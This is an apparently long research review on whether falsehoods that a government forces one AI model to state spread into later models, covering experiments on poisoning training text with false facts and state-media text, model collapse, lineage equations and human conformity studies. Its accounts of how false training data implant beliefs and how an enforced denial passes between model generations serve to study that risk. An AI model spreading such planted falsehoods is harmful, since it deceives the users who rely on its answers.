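An earlier version of the paper argued that networks favour whichever account is easier to compress. A network has to store random errors one by one, while a single rule, true or false, covers thousands of problems. If this were the cause, networks should favour the truth more strongly when the false rule takes more storage.

Two experiments seemed to support the idea until Krestnikov applied the new measure. Going from one false rule to two, chosen at random for each problem, raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the share stayed at 48%. Krestnikov then used a false rule that altered the result of a multiplication by an amount taken from a table. Lengthening the table from one entry to 64 made the rule harder to store, but the share did not rise (55.6% with one entry, 51.3% with 64). Krestnikov withdrew the claim and kept compression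 in the revised paper only as the idea that motivated the work.

Predictability appears to matter more. In a further test, a digit visible in each problem determined which wrong answer from the same list appeared in the training text. Networks that could learn this pattern gave the correct solution a share of only 43% to 45%. The correct solution still beat the wrong answer that the pattern selected, so this doesn't show that the networks had come to prefer the falsehood. They may just have become less confident in the correct solution.

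The one-entry table is an exception to the main result. Its single, consistent false rule adds the same amount every time, yet networks of every size still favoured the truth. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but notes that this rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct. A flat denial of the bridge collapse similarly leaves the related facts in place. If that is why the networks favoured the truth, Model B would learn a bare denial less readily than the alternative history, though no experiment has tested this.

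### What could still favour the truth

The ministry's account is consistent by design, so whatever helps a network discount scattered errors probably won't protect Model B from it. Model B can learn that the bridge collapsed only if something else in its training text favours the true account. This could be more pages supporting it, signs that its sources are more reliable, or connections to other facts. Krestnikov's main experiment used equal numbers of pages for each account and largely excluded the other two factors, so it cannot show how well they work.

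The networks preferred the false solution more often when more of the solutions followed the false rule. They preferred it in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Correct solutions did better as a minority when the errors were random. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct ones still received 36% of the probability, rather than the 20% their frequency alone would predict. If most pages about the bridge repeated the ministry's account, Model B would probably learn that account. If the same number of pages each told a different false story, the collapse might still be the single most probable version.

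A false statement's influence depends on how many copies of it enter the training text, which can be very different from the number of independent reports. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million articles by state-owned and state-funded media from FineWeb, a widely used collection of pretraining text. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million of them. FineWeb's makers remove duplicates only within each crawl of the web, so an article that stays online can enter the training text repeatedly.

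Cues about a text's source look less dependable. Model B might learn to predict ministries and newspapers each in its own style, but that would not help it determine which is accurate. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models given conflicting texts followed the more formal and polished one, which would often be the official one. Citing respected institutions made no difference in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

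Connections between facts should help more, because a network that has learned about the collapse can also better predict pages about the inquiry and the ferry. Krestnikov reports one hint of this in a variant with chained verification, where networks preferred the correct solution to the consistent false one more often, but this was measured only by pair accuracy. An alternative history would weaken this protection because it also accounts for the pages about the inquiry and the ferry.

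Tian and Rizoiu (2026) offer indirect evidence on how far a bare falsehood spreads in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They further trained eight existing models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 sentences for each false fact. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. They then asked each model seven yes–no questions, each asking whether the capital was among four named cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from the answers.

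This procedure picked the false capital only 3% to 21% of the time, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true sentences. So most of what the models knew about the real capitals still influenced their answers when the question took another form. But the share of correct picks fell, by up to 26 points in one model, because some mixtures of true and false answers pointed to a third city. Training on the truth afterwards restored the direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them. Model B might likewise learn from new data to say that the bridge collapsed, and still give muddled answers about how people crossed the river.

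### Real posts and state media

The same study tested real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Tian and Rizoiu further trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text.

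The models then answered 12 requests, such as one for a public briefing on the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts, compared with three from those trained on corrected posts and one from those trained on neutral text. Ten of the 12 requests did not mention arson. Qwen3.5's original pretraining data presumably included accurate coverage of the fires, but that did not prevent the effect.

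The models often retained the story but not the false number. Even when the researchers changed the number in the posts to the correct 24, the misleading wording still led models to generate claims that there had been arrests. After training on the ministry's alternative history, Model B might similarly lose the supposed death toll but still reproduce the claim that a ferry sank. The whole run covered only 256,000 tokens, though, and the false posts came at the end of the model's training. The same percentage of false posts spread through the trillions of tokens used in ordinary pretraining could have a different effect.

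The best evidence about web-scale text concerns state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for documents that shared long passages with news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.

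Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had copied the wording but had no identifiable official source. A developer who excluded the ministry's website from Model B's training text could therefore leave in most of the pages that repeat the ministry's account.

Commercial models appear to have trained on state-media text. When Waight and colleagues gave the models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, the models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

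The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on different kinds of Chinese documents, then gave each version ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. Llama 2 had previously seen relatively little Chinese text, so it may have been unusually easy to influence.

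Commercial models show a matching pattern. In 75% of comparisons, human raters judged GPT-3.5's answers about China more favourable when the question was in Chinese than when it was in English, but they found no difference on other subjects. Across 37 countries, models tended to describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. These comparisons cannot rule out other causes, such as differences in what ordinary people write in each language. Waight and colleagues base their argument on the agreement between all the studies.

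Their experiments measure how favourably models describe a government, so a model could praise a ministry and still report that the bridge fell. But the experiments show that official text can change a model's answers even when the people who wrote it have no control over the model, and that ordinary post-training does not necessarily undo the change.

### Silence and denial

A government can try to keep an event out of a later model's answers by removing true reports or by adding false ones. Suppose that 1,000 web pages report the bridge collapse and that Model B reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If the ministry has 900 of the pages removed, Model B still gives only the true account, because the remaining 100 pages all agree. If the ministry leaves the reports up and publishes 1,000 pages of false history, Model B gives the true account 50% of the time. If it does both, 100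 true pages and 1,000 false ones remain, and Model B gives the true account about 9% of the time.

This simple calculation leaves out the main danger of silence: a network may fail to learn a fact that too few pages mention. Krestnikov cites studies that found models know a fact better when more documents mention it. If no pages mention the collapse, Model B has no record of it to learn from, like the model trained only on text from before 1931. A page denying that the bridge fell at least suggests that somebody thinks it did, while an alternative history need not mention a collapse at all.

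Model A's behaviour affects which of these happens. If it refuses to discuss the bridge, people who rely on it will write fewer pages on the subject, but those pages won't contradict the newspapers. If its outputs give the alternative history, people will publish more pages that repeat it.

Both processes appear in Li and colleagues' data on English-language pages from state media. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. That share first rose sharply in late 2016, when pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while pages from independent ones held steady. It began another sharp rise in late 2024, when pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold, probably because publishers had blocked the programs that collect web text for training.

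The researchers applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every earlier year. This matters because the monitoring group they relied on had just reclassified the US government's international broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 classifications, the rise was from 33% to 82%. A controlled outlet can report accurately, and all state media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. The balance could matter more in smaller languages. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual collection, and more than half of those came from controlled outlets. If people had written about the Ostrey Bridge mainly in such a language, a handful of publishers could determine what Model B learned about it.

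Silence and denial also need different repairs. If the true reports are missing and nothing contradicts them, a developer can restore the newspaper archive before pretraining Model B. If there are 1,000 false pages, by the same simple calculation, the developer would need 9,000 true ones to bring the true account back to 90%. Deleting the false pages would reduce the number of true ones needed, but the developer would first have to find them, including copies that no longer carry the ministry's name.

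## Does the loss grow over many model generations?

If Model B trains on pages that Model A wrote, Model C may train on pages that Model B wrote, and so on. In experiments where each model trains only on its predecessor's output, rare knowledge disappears over a few generations. The loss usually levels off when each generation also trains on text from outside the model line. These experiments span many generations, but nearly all study accidental loss, and most measure what models write or predict rather than what a truth probe finds inside them. Nobody appears to have followed a denied fact through several generations.

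### Why rare facts disappear first

Suppose for a moment that Model A is honest, and that a share q of its statements concern the Ostrey Bridge. If Model B's developer collects M statements from Model A, the chance that none of them mentions the bridge is

(1 − q)^M.

If Model A generates 10,000 statements, a fact that makes up one in 10,000 of its output has a 37% chance of not appearing. A fact ten times as common will almost certainly appear. If Model B trains only on these statements, it never learns the missing fact and can't pass it to Model C or any later model.

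In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this kind of decline model collapse. The model first loses rare content, and later its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Sampling is enough to cause collapse, though imperfect networks and training add to the problem. In a simple mathematical version, where each generation copies the frequencies in a fixed-size sample from the one before, the process always ends with a single item repeated forever.

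Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters. The model wrote a continuation of each passage in a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the researchers trained the next generation on those continuations. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original articles. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance degraded only slightly. Later generations gained errors as well as losing content, producing text that the first model would never have written.

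The loss also depends on how a developer samples the text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that settings which favour a model's most probable words remove rare events from the output. A fact that would otherwise appear in one of every 10,000 statements from Model A may then never appear, however many statements the developer collects.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

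Older web text remains available when developers train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories, starting each generation from new random weights. Error on held-out stories rose over the generations when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Replacing the data with ever larger synthetic sets slowed the rise in error but did not stop it.

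For linear models, they proved that error stays bounded when data accumulate. Suppose one round of training on sampled data adds a squared error of e. With replacement, n rounds add about n × e. With accumulation, the samples from round i are only one part in i of the data, and their contribution to squared error shrinks with the square of that share:

total added error ≈ e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

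The sum never exceeds 1.65. After ten rounds, the lineage has added 10e with replacement and about 1.55e with accumulation.

This proof relies on errors that vary randomly around the truth, whereas a ministry's denial is the same in every round. Accumulation keeps true reports in the training text, but they can still become a small minority. If an archive holds 1,000 true reports of the bridge collapse and each generation adds 1,000 denials, true reports make up half of the statements after one generation and a tenth after nine.

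Average error can also hide the loss of rare content. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the models still generated the main kinds of variation but no longer seemed to produce glasses. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, which explains some of the literature's apparent contradictions. For instance, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reported that collapse can occur when only 1% of the training data is synthetic. In that paper, collapse means that adding more data eventually stops improving the model, which can happen even if the error stays below a fixed limit.

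Schaeffer and colleagues, including two researchers who worked on the accumulation study, think average error is unlikely to rise catastrophically under realistic conditions. They expect models to lose rare content, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

### An equation for what a lineage holds

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) approaches the problem through cultural evolution, the study of how knowledge and skills pass between people. This field describes two ways in which copying loses knowledge. The first is lossy copying, in which each copy falls a little short of the original. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich used this to explain the loss of complex skills in small populations. The second is that the world changes and even a perfect copy goes out of date. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying, because it takes little effort, then spreads until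 the population is no better off than one in which nobody copies, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

Le combines both in one equation. Take a large set of similar facts, and let q_t be the share of them that generation t holds. The equation has three other quantities:

- φ is the probability that fresh data alone supply a fact to the next generation.
- σ is the probability that synthetic text transmits a fact that the previous generation held.
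- u is the probability that a fact changes between one generation and the next.

The next generation holds a fact if fresh data supply it. Otherwise, which has probability 1 − φ, the previous generation must have held it, the synthetic text must transmit it, and it must still be true. So

q_{t+1} = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q_t.

When the share stops changing, q_{t+1} and q_t have the same value, q*. Collecting the terms in q* on one side gives

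q* = φ ÷ (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)).

If φ is zero, q* is zero whenever copying is imperfect or facts change, so without fresh data even a small loss per generation eventually removes everything.

The value of φ usually differs from the share of the training text that is fresh. A fact that appears in one of every 10,000 sentences has a 26% chance of appearing in 3,000 fresh sentences and a 45% chance of appearing in 6,000. Doubling the fresh text less than doubles φ, because some of the extra sentences repeat facts the others already contain.

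### Lineages of small models

Le first tested lossy copying on models that predict each word from the two before it. The models learned from *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick*, and each of 12 generations trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks. Le counted how many rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) remained in the training text.

Lineages that trained only on their own output kept 20% of the rare words from the first book and 18% from the second. Lineages given 30% fresh text kept 75% and 73%, and those that retained all past text kept 100% from both. A calculation that only drew words at random from the previous generation's text predicted the share kept to within three percentage points in every case. Chance in sampling therefore accounts for almost all of the loss in these models.

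OPT-125m, by contrast, kept more of its rare words than would be expected from random drawing. Le trained it for ten generations on Wikipedia text, restarting each generation from the same pretrained weights. When trained only on its own output, the model kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% expected from random drawing. It kept 81% when 30% of the text was fresh. Le's explanation is that the pretrained weights kept supplying words that the training text had lost.

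These figures describe the words in the training text, which are only a rough stand-in for facts in a model. Le therefore invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. Each training set stated where they lived in sentences such as "X lives in Y", with some people appearing hundreds of times and others about once. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability u. Le then asked every OPT-125m model where each person lived.

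In some lineages, each generation started from the original pretrained weights, which contained nothing about these people, while in others it started from the previous generation's weights. The table gives results with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10. An outdated answer names a city where the person used to live.

| Facts changing per generation | Fresh start: correct | Fresh start: outdated | Inherited weights: correct | Inherited weights: outdated |
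|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Lineages trained entirely on fresh text answered 52% to 55% of questions correctly at every rate of change. Lineages that inherited weights scored higher when nothing changed, because each generation added new facts to those it already had.

For fresh-start lineages, Le estimated φ and σ in the unchanging world and used them to predict results in the changing ones. For people mentioned a few times per training set, the predicted share of correct answers was off by 2.3 percentage points on average. Le could not fit the equation reliably for the most frequently mentioned people, for whom accuracy hardly declined. The equation also fit poorly when models inherited weights, so it describes what passes through text, and lineages that pass on weights need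 a separate model.

### What inherited weights carry forward

A model that starts from an earlier model's weights can inherit its falsehoods. In Le's changing world, models with inherited weights gave two to four times as many outdated answers as models that started fresh. If the ministry withdrew its order and the next developer continued from Model A's weights, Model B would inherit a tendency to deny the collapse, which new reports would have to overcome. The comparison is imperfect because Le's outdated answers had once been true, while the claim that the bridge stood through 2019 never was. But the weights need not distinguish between these two kinds of claim.

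Le recorded only each model's most probable answer, so an older answer could have remained as a less probable one. Davidson and colleagues found that models could accept both the old and the new answer after an update.

Fresh starts did better in other tests. Le trained OPT-125m lineages on summaries of research papers written after the model's pretraining, with 30% fresh text. Rare words were about 1.6 times less probable under fresh-start models than under models trained only on fresh text, and about 2.3 times less probable under models with inherited weights. The fresh-start lineages had levelled off by the later generations, but those with inherited weights were still getting worse.

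Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, made a similar comparison over 50 generations using technical text and two measures, neither of which tested factual knowledge. One, a logarithmic measure of the diversity of the models' output, fell by 151 with fresh starts and by 1,537 with inherited weights. The second, more conservative measure barely changed with inherited weights, which they attribute to its insensitivity to early losses.

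The difference probably depends on what the original weights contain. OPT-125m had already learned many rare words in pretraining, and repeated training on synthetic text eroded that knowledge. It had never encountered Le's invented people, so restarting from the original weights erased everything earlier generations had learned about them. Restarting preserves knowledge of the bridge collapse only if the developer returns to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that already contains it.

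*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed a harmless trait down ten generations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, starting each student from the same base model. The internal signal of the trait dropped sharply at the first step and then declined slowly. Extrapolating from this trend, the study estimates that the signal would still be at 51% of the original teacher's level after 30 generations and 45% after 100. Ten generations are too few to show whether the signal would eventually reach zero, and the researchers had to know the trait in advance to measure it. It is unknown whether a denied fact would leave such a persistent trace.

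### If every model denies the collapse

Le does not apply the equation to enforced falsehoods, so the example here is an extension of the paper. Take 100 past events like the bridge collapse. Suppose that fresh data supply each one with probability φ = 0.3, and that synthetic text transmits it with probability σ = 0.9. What happened in the past does not change, so u = 0. Then

q* = 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.81,

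and the lineage holds about 81 of the 100 events. The match with OPT-125m's 0.81 is a coincidence.

Suppose a government orders every model to deny all 100 events. Synthetic text no longer transmits any of them, so σ falls to 0 and q* falls to 0.3, which is what fresh data alone supply. The drop takes one generation. The 30 events that survive can differ from model to model because each developer collects a different sample of fresh text. Knowledge of the collapse might be present in Model B, missing from Model C and present again in Model D.

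If the government lifted the order and σ returned to 0.9, the share would rise to 0.49 in the next generation and 0.76 after five generations. Recovery is slower than loss because each generation can copy only what the previous one retained. By this account, the damage from denial is lasting but not permanent, provided that fresh data continue to arrive.

The example treats φ and σ as independent and fixed. Le warns against this because a fact is more likely to disappear in copying when the training text contains fewer copies of it, and fresh data change the number of copies. Less fresh reporting would therefore lower σ as well as φ.

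The equation also leaves out the rival claim, because it counts a fact as held if fresh data supply it at all, whatever else the text contains. That is reasonable when synthetic text merely omits the collapse, as it would if every model refused to discuss the bridge. A denial adds a competing answer, which can outnumber the true one. Suppose the training text contains nine statements about the bridge, each with a 30% chance of being a fresh, true report, and the rest are denials. There is a 96% chance that at least one is true, but only a 10% chance that most of them are. A model that repeats the majority view would usually deny the collapse, even when its training text included a true report.

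Deliberate selection can also remove a fact much faster than chance does. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, use model collapse to remove private information. They sample several answers to a sensitive question from the model, favour those that differ most from its original answer, train the model on the selection and repeat. Suppose a developer samples two answers about the bridge in each round and trains on one that omits the bridge's collapse whenever possible. The probability p of mentioning the collapse then becomes p² after each round, because the chosen answer mentions it only if both answers do. Starting from 0.9, the probability falls to 0.43 after three rounds and 0.03 after five. Choosing between the two answers at random would leave the expected probability at 0.9.

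Scholten and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 12 billion parameters, and it removed information from outputs more effectively than existing methods. They aimed to change outputs, so the models might still store the information internally.

### Who keeps supplying the truth?

Fresh data come from people, who may stop finding things out if they can ask a model. Le represents this choice with a simple model. Some people establish each fact for themselves at a cost c, where being right is worth 1, so they end up with 1 − c. Everyone else asks the current model for free and ends up, on average, with its accuracy a. If a is above 1 − c, more people ask the model and repeat its answers, less fresh text reaches the next model, and accuracy falls. The process settles at

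a = 1 − c.

With a cost of 0.3, the model is right 70% of the time and people are no better off than they were without it, which is Rogers' paradox again. If copying is perfect, the fresh share of the text needed to sustain this is

f* = u(1 − c) ÷ (c(1 − u)).

When 5% of facts change per generation, the required share, f*, is 12%. In Le's simulation, it rises to 32% if the model repeats the majority claim in its training text, because statements of the new truth must outnumber statements of the old claim before the model adopts it. This is the closest the paper comes to simulating a claim that competes with the truth.

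A ministry could weaken the supply of fresh data by closing archives or punishing people who investigate. In Le's formula, that would raise the cost, c. At c = 0.6, the model's accuracy would settle at 40% and the fresh share at 3.5%. Even these figures may be optimistic for the Ostrey Bridge, because the formula assumes that people notice when wrong answers harm them. Someone who lives far from the river might never find out that Model A was wrong.

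If users can verify an answer at a payoff loss of 0.05 and investigate only when it is wrong, the average payoff in Le's example rises from 0.70 to 0.93. A public copy of the bridge inquiry would make this kind of checking possible. Le has tested these results only by calculation and simulation, without real users or trained models.

### From small models to large ones

The basic sampling argument applies at any scale, because no model can learn a fact from text that never mentions it. The speed of loss at one scale is much harder to apply to another. In the simple version where each generation copies the previous one's frequencies, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the time to total collapse grows with the amount of data, and that trillions of models could be trained before anyone noticed the collapse beginning. But a fact mentioned on only five web pages could disappear in one generation,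 long before total collapse.

Developers also can't determine from experiments on small models how much fresh text a large model needs. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, say that the exact minimum ratio of human to synthetic data is still an open question, and that an earlier mathematical bound can become uninformative for very large problems. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested synthetic text in large-scale pretraining, but for only one generation.

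Commercial models show no general decline so far. *Beyond Questions* (2026) asked nine successive OpenAI models to state facts about 200 subjects. A combined score for accuracy and completeness rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, with some drops in between. Many things besides training text changed between those models, so the rise doesn't show that synthetic text is harmless. The models could also have lost a few facts even as the overall score rose.

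Training a model on its own text does not always reduce its abilities. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a short run of this training improved a small Qwen model at reasoning, mathematics and code. In another family of models, exact recall of memorised passages fell by more than 95% while test scores held steady or improved. If little-known facts are lost in the same way, a developer who looked only at test scores would not notice.

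Random loss is a poor guide to which facts a government could remove, because it rarely affects famous events, and a ministry can choose to deny one. Separate lineages should also lose different rare facts by chance, so comparing models from several developers could reveal the gaps. If an order bound every developer, all their models would lose the same fact, and the comparison would not reveal it.

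### What to keep

Le's equation implies that a developer can protect a fact by keeping φ above zero. The simplest way is to include the original reports in every generation's training text, which preserved every rare word in Le's lineages. To protect a fact that is repeatedly denied, the developer would also have to limit how much synthetic text joins the archive or give the original reports more weight.

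Checkpoints saved before the denial training keep their knowledge, whatever later text omits or contradicts, but they would need fresh data about anything that happened since. As of 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model that had started from its predecessor's weights, though some smaller developers do build on existing models. A developer who reuses weights should record which version it used and what training that version had already received.

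It is harder to work out later which text a model wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that the model-collapse studies it reviews offer no way to determine whether an unlabelled body of text contains synthetic data. Without labels, the developer of Model C cannot tell whether 1,000 pages denying the collapse come from 1,000 writers or from one model trained to deny it.

Filtering for plausible text could make the problem worse. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output that the model found most probable, only 5% of rare words survived, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. In a lineage trained to deny the collapse, such a filter might discard the true reports. Le did not test a filter that checks claims against outside evidence, such as the findings of the bridge inquiry.

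## Does enforced public falsehood change private belief in people?

Researchers have studied both people whose governments made them deny facts and the generations that followed. People who state a falsehood under pressure usually still know the truth, though inventing details to support the falsehood can distort their memory. Later generations are more vulnerable to the falsehood because they never witnessed the event and depend on what others are willing to tell them. None of these studies tested any step by which one AI model's falsehoods might affect later models. Their findings apply to models only as far as people and models are alike, which varies considerably from one point of comparison to the next.

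### Public answers and private judgement

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, asked groups of male students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Only one person in each group was a real subject. The others, usually seven to nine, had rehearsed with the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer aloud in 12 of the 18 rounds. The subject answered after hearing all but one of them. The task was easy. When 37 students wrote down their answers without this pressure, they got 0.7% of the same comparisons wrong. The 123 subjects who faced a unanimous majority got 36.8% wrong.

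Individuals varied widely around that average. Of the 123 subjects, 29 never made an error and six made an error in every one of the 12 rounds. The Psychologist reports that textbooks often mention the 75% of subjects who conformed at least once, but not the 95% who defied the group at least once.

Asch tested the effect of speaking in public by having 14 subjects write their answers while the majority still spoke aloud. Errors fell to 12.5%, and when the majority picked the line that was furthest off, none of these subjects followed. The written answers were not fully private, since all but one subject assumed that the experimenter would compare them with the majority's. The group was also small, but the result suggests that subjects did not believe most of the wrong answers they gave aloud in the original experiment.

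Asch's interviews support this only in part. Some subjects knew the group was wrong and went along to avoid standing out, and one of them said agreeing took more effort than disagreeing. Others decided that so many people could not all be mistaken. One described himself as "visually sure I was right" but certain in his judgement that he was wrong. A few denied giving way. Asch doubted that the lines had looked different to them and suspected they had adopted the majority's judgement without admitting it to themselves. As with Model A, the same wrong answer could come from different internal states.

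Repeated pressure to give a false answer did not make people give in significantly more often, at least within one session. Asch put 19 subjects through 36 rounds of pressure in a row. They averaged 4.05 errors in the first 12 rounds, 4.68 in the next 12 and 4.78 in the last 12, differences small enough to be chance. He warned that much longer pressure might have other effects.

The size of the falsehood mattered more. When the majority misjudged a pair of lines that differed by a quarter of an inch, 18 subjects erred 56.7% of the time, compared with 25.7% when the difference was three-quarters of an inch. According to FORRT's *Conformity*, even one ally can weaken the majority's influence.

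### Does the attitude follow the statement?

The psychologist Leon Festinger argued that people who say something they don't believe feel an unpleasant inconsistency, called cognitive dissonance, and may relieve it by changing the belief. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treated its strength as depending on

D ÷ (D + C),

where D is the weight of everything that conflicts with the statement and C is the weight of everything that justifies making it. Suppose a private opinion gives D a weight of 4. With a weak reason to lie, C = 1, the ratio is 0.8. With a strong reason, C = 6, it is 0.4. The theory therefore predicts that a ministry that threatens people with prison will change their private opinions less than one that uses just enough pressure to make them comply.

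To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had students spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. They then paid some students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. In a seemingly unrelated interview, the students rated the tasks from −5 (extremely boring) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The average rating was −0.45 for students who had not lied, −0.05 for those paid $20 and +1.35 for those paid $1.

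Festinger and Carlsmith reported excluding seven students from the $1 condition and four from the $20 condition, which left only 20 in each. Some of them had refused the job or told the next participant the truth. Such people may also be the least likely to change their minds, so excluding more of them from one condition could exaggerate the difference between the two.

Later researchers usually varied whether people had a choice, instead of how much they were paid, reasoning that someone who could have refused has no outside excuse for complying. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated one such experiment from 1983, which had only ten people per condition, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most participants argued for raising their own university's tuition fees, some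 because they were told to and others after a reminder that they were free to refuse. A comparison group proposed other topics for the university to consider.

The table gives average agreement with the policy on a scale from 1 to 9. The change column covers only students who answered both times, so it can differ slightly from the gap between the other two columns.

| Essay | Before | After | Change |
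|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, free to refuse | 1.60 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| For the policy, under instruction | 1.66 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| On other topics | 1.62 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Arguing for higher fees moved students' attitudes about half a point more than writing on other topics did. Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference, even though the students who had it felt freer. On average, students who had just argued for higher fees still strongly opposed them.

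It is unclear whether dissonance caused even this small shift. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort than the comparison group. But among those free to refuse, the most uncomfortable ended up least favourable to the policy. If people changed their minds to relieve discomfort, one might expect the opposite. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith describe earlier experiments in which people who improvised a speech against their own opinion changed their minds more than people who heard the speech or read out a prepared one.

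One critique of the replication, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, suggests that laboratory settings or changes over time could explain why the effect of choice did not appear. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024), a reply to commentaries, maintains that there are substantial concerns about the method's reliability. The replication did not repeat the $1 experiment itself, so it casts doubt on that result but does not refute it.

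These experiments measured how much people liked something. A student can become more favorable to higher fees without forgetting the current fee, and a resident of the town by the Ostrey Bridge could come to approve of the ministry's silence and still remember the collapse.

### Does the memory follow the statement?

Experiments on witnesses are closer to the case of a denied event. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues showed people a film clip and then made them answer questions about things it had not shown, even if they objected that they were guessing. For example, they asked where a man was bleeding when he had not bled. A week later, some participants remembered the invented details as part of the film, more often when the interviewer had told them their answer was right.

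The effect worsened with time. Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008), in *Inventing Stories*, forced people to make up whole episodes. The participants resisted strongly and developed few false memories in the first week, but after eight weeks they reported the invented episodes about half the time when asked to recall what they had seen. This is probably because people forget where an idea came from sooner than they forget the idea.

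A bare denial seems to do less harm to the memory of an event. In *Denial-Induced Forgetting*, Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2016) had people deny seeing details that they had seen. These people were later more likely to forget that they had discussed the details with the interviewer, but their memory of the details themselves was much less affected. Hearing someone else deny the details, by contrast, weakened people's belief that they had seen them.

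*Following the Crowd* (Edelson, Sharot and colleagues, 2011) measured how much of this influence lasts. Participants watched a film in groups of five and answered questions about it alone a few days later. They then retook the test after seeing false answers that supposedly came from the rest of their group. On questions they had first answered correctly, they now gave the group's wrong answer about 68% of the time. A week later, the researchers told them that the group's answers had been random and tested them once more. Participants repeated the error in about 41% of the cases where they had conformed, and returned to their original answer in the rest.

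So about 28% of the targeted questions (0.68 × 0.41) ended with a lasting error, although people sometimes change a correct answer without any pressure. The 59% of errors that people corrected are evidence of compliance, or of doubt that went away once they learned that the group's answers meant nothing. The 41% that lasted suggest that the memory itself had changed. The questions were about small details of a film, and a man who saw the bridge fall would surely be harder to mislead about whether it fell than about the colour of the first car to go over.

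Together, the experiments suggest that a witness who tells an inspector "nothing happened here" will probably keep the memory. A witness is more likely to lose it if the ministry makes them write a detailed false account of an overloaded ferry, especially months later and if the neighbours all tell the same story.

### From unsayable to unthought

Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) starts from preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference. To be convincing, people who do this must also misstate what they know. A resident who pretends to support the ministry cannot keep mentioning the bridge inquiry, so the facts disappear from conversation along with the opinion, even if every witness still remembers them.

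Nobody can investigate everything, so what each person knows privately depends partly on what others say in public. As the older residents die, pretended support for the official account gives way to sincere belief, because the people who now hold it have never heard the reasons against it.

Kuran expects this ignorance to spread furthest where people learn about a subject mainly from others, no dissenter keeps raising it, and little information comes in from outside. He expects it to be rare where people have direct experience of the subject. His main cases are Eastern European communism, India's caste system and racial inequality in the United States, which all concern how people judge institutions and policies. A single event like a bridge collapse is a little outside that range, but the same reasoning seems to hold.

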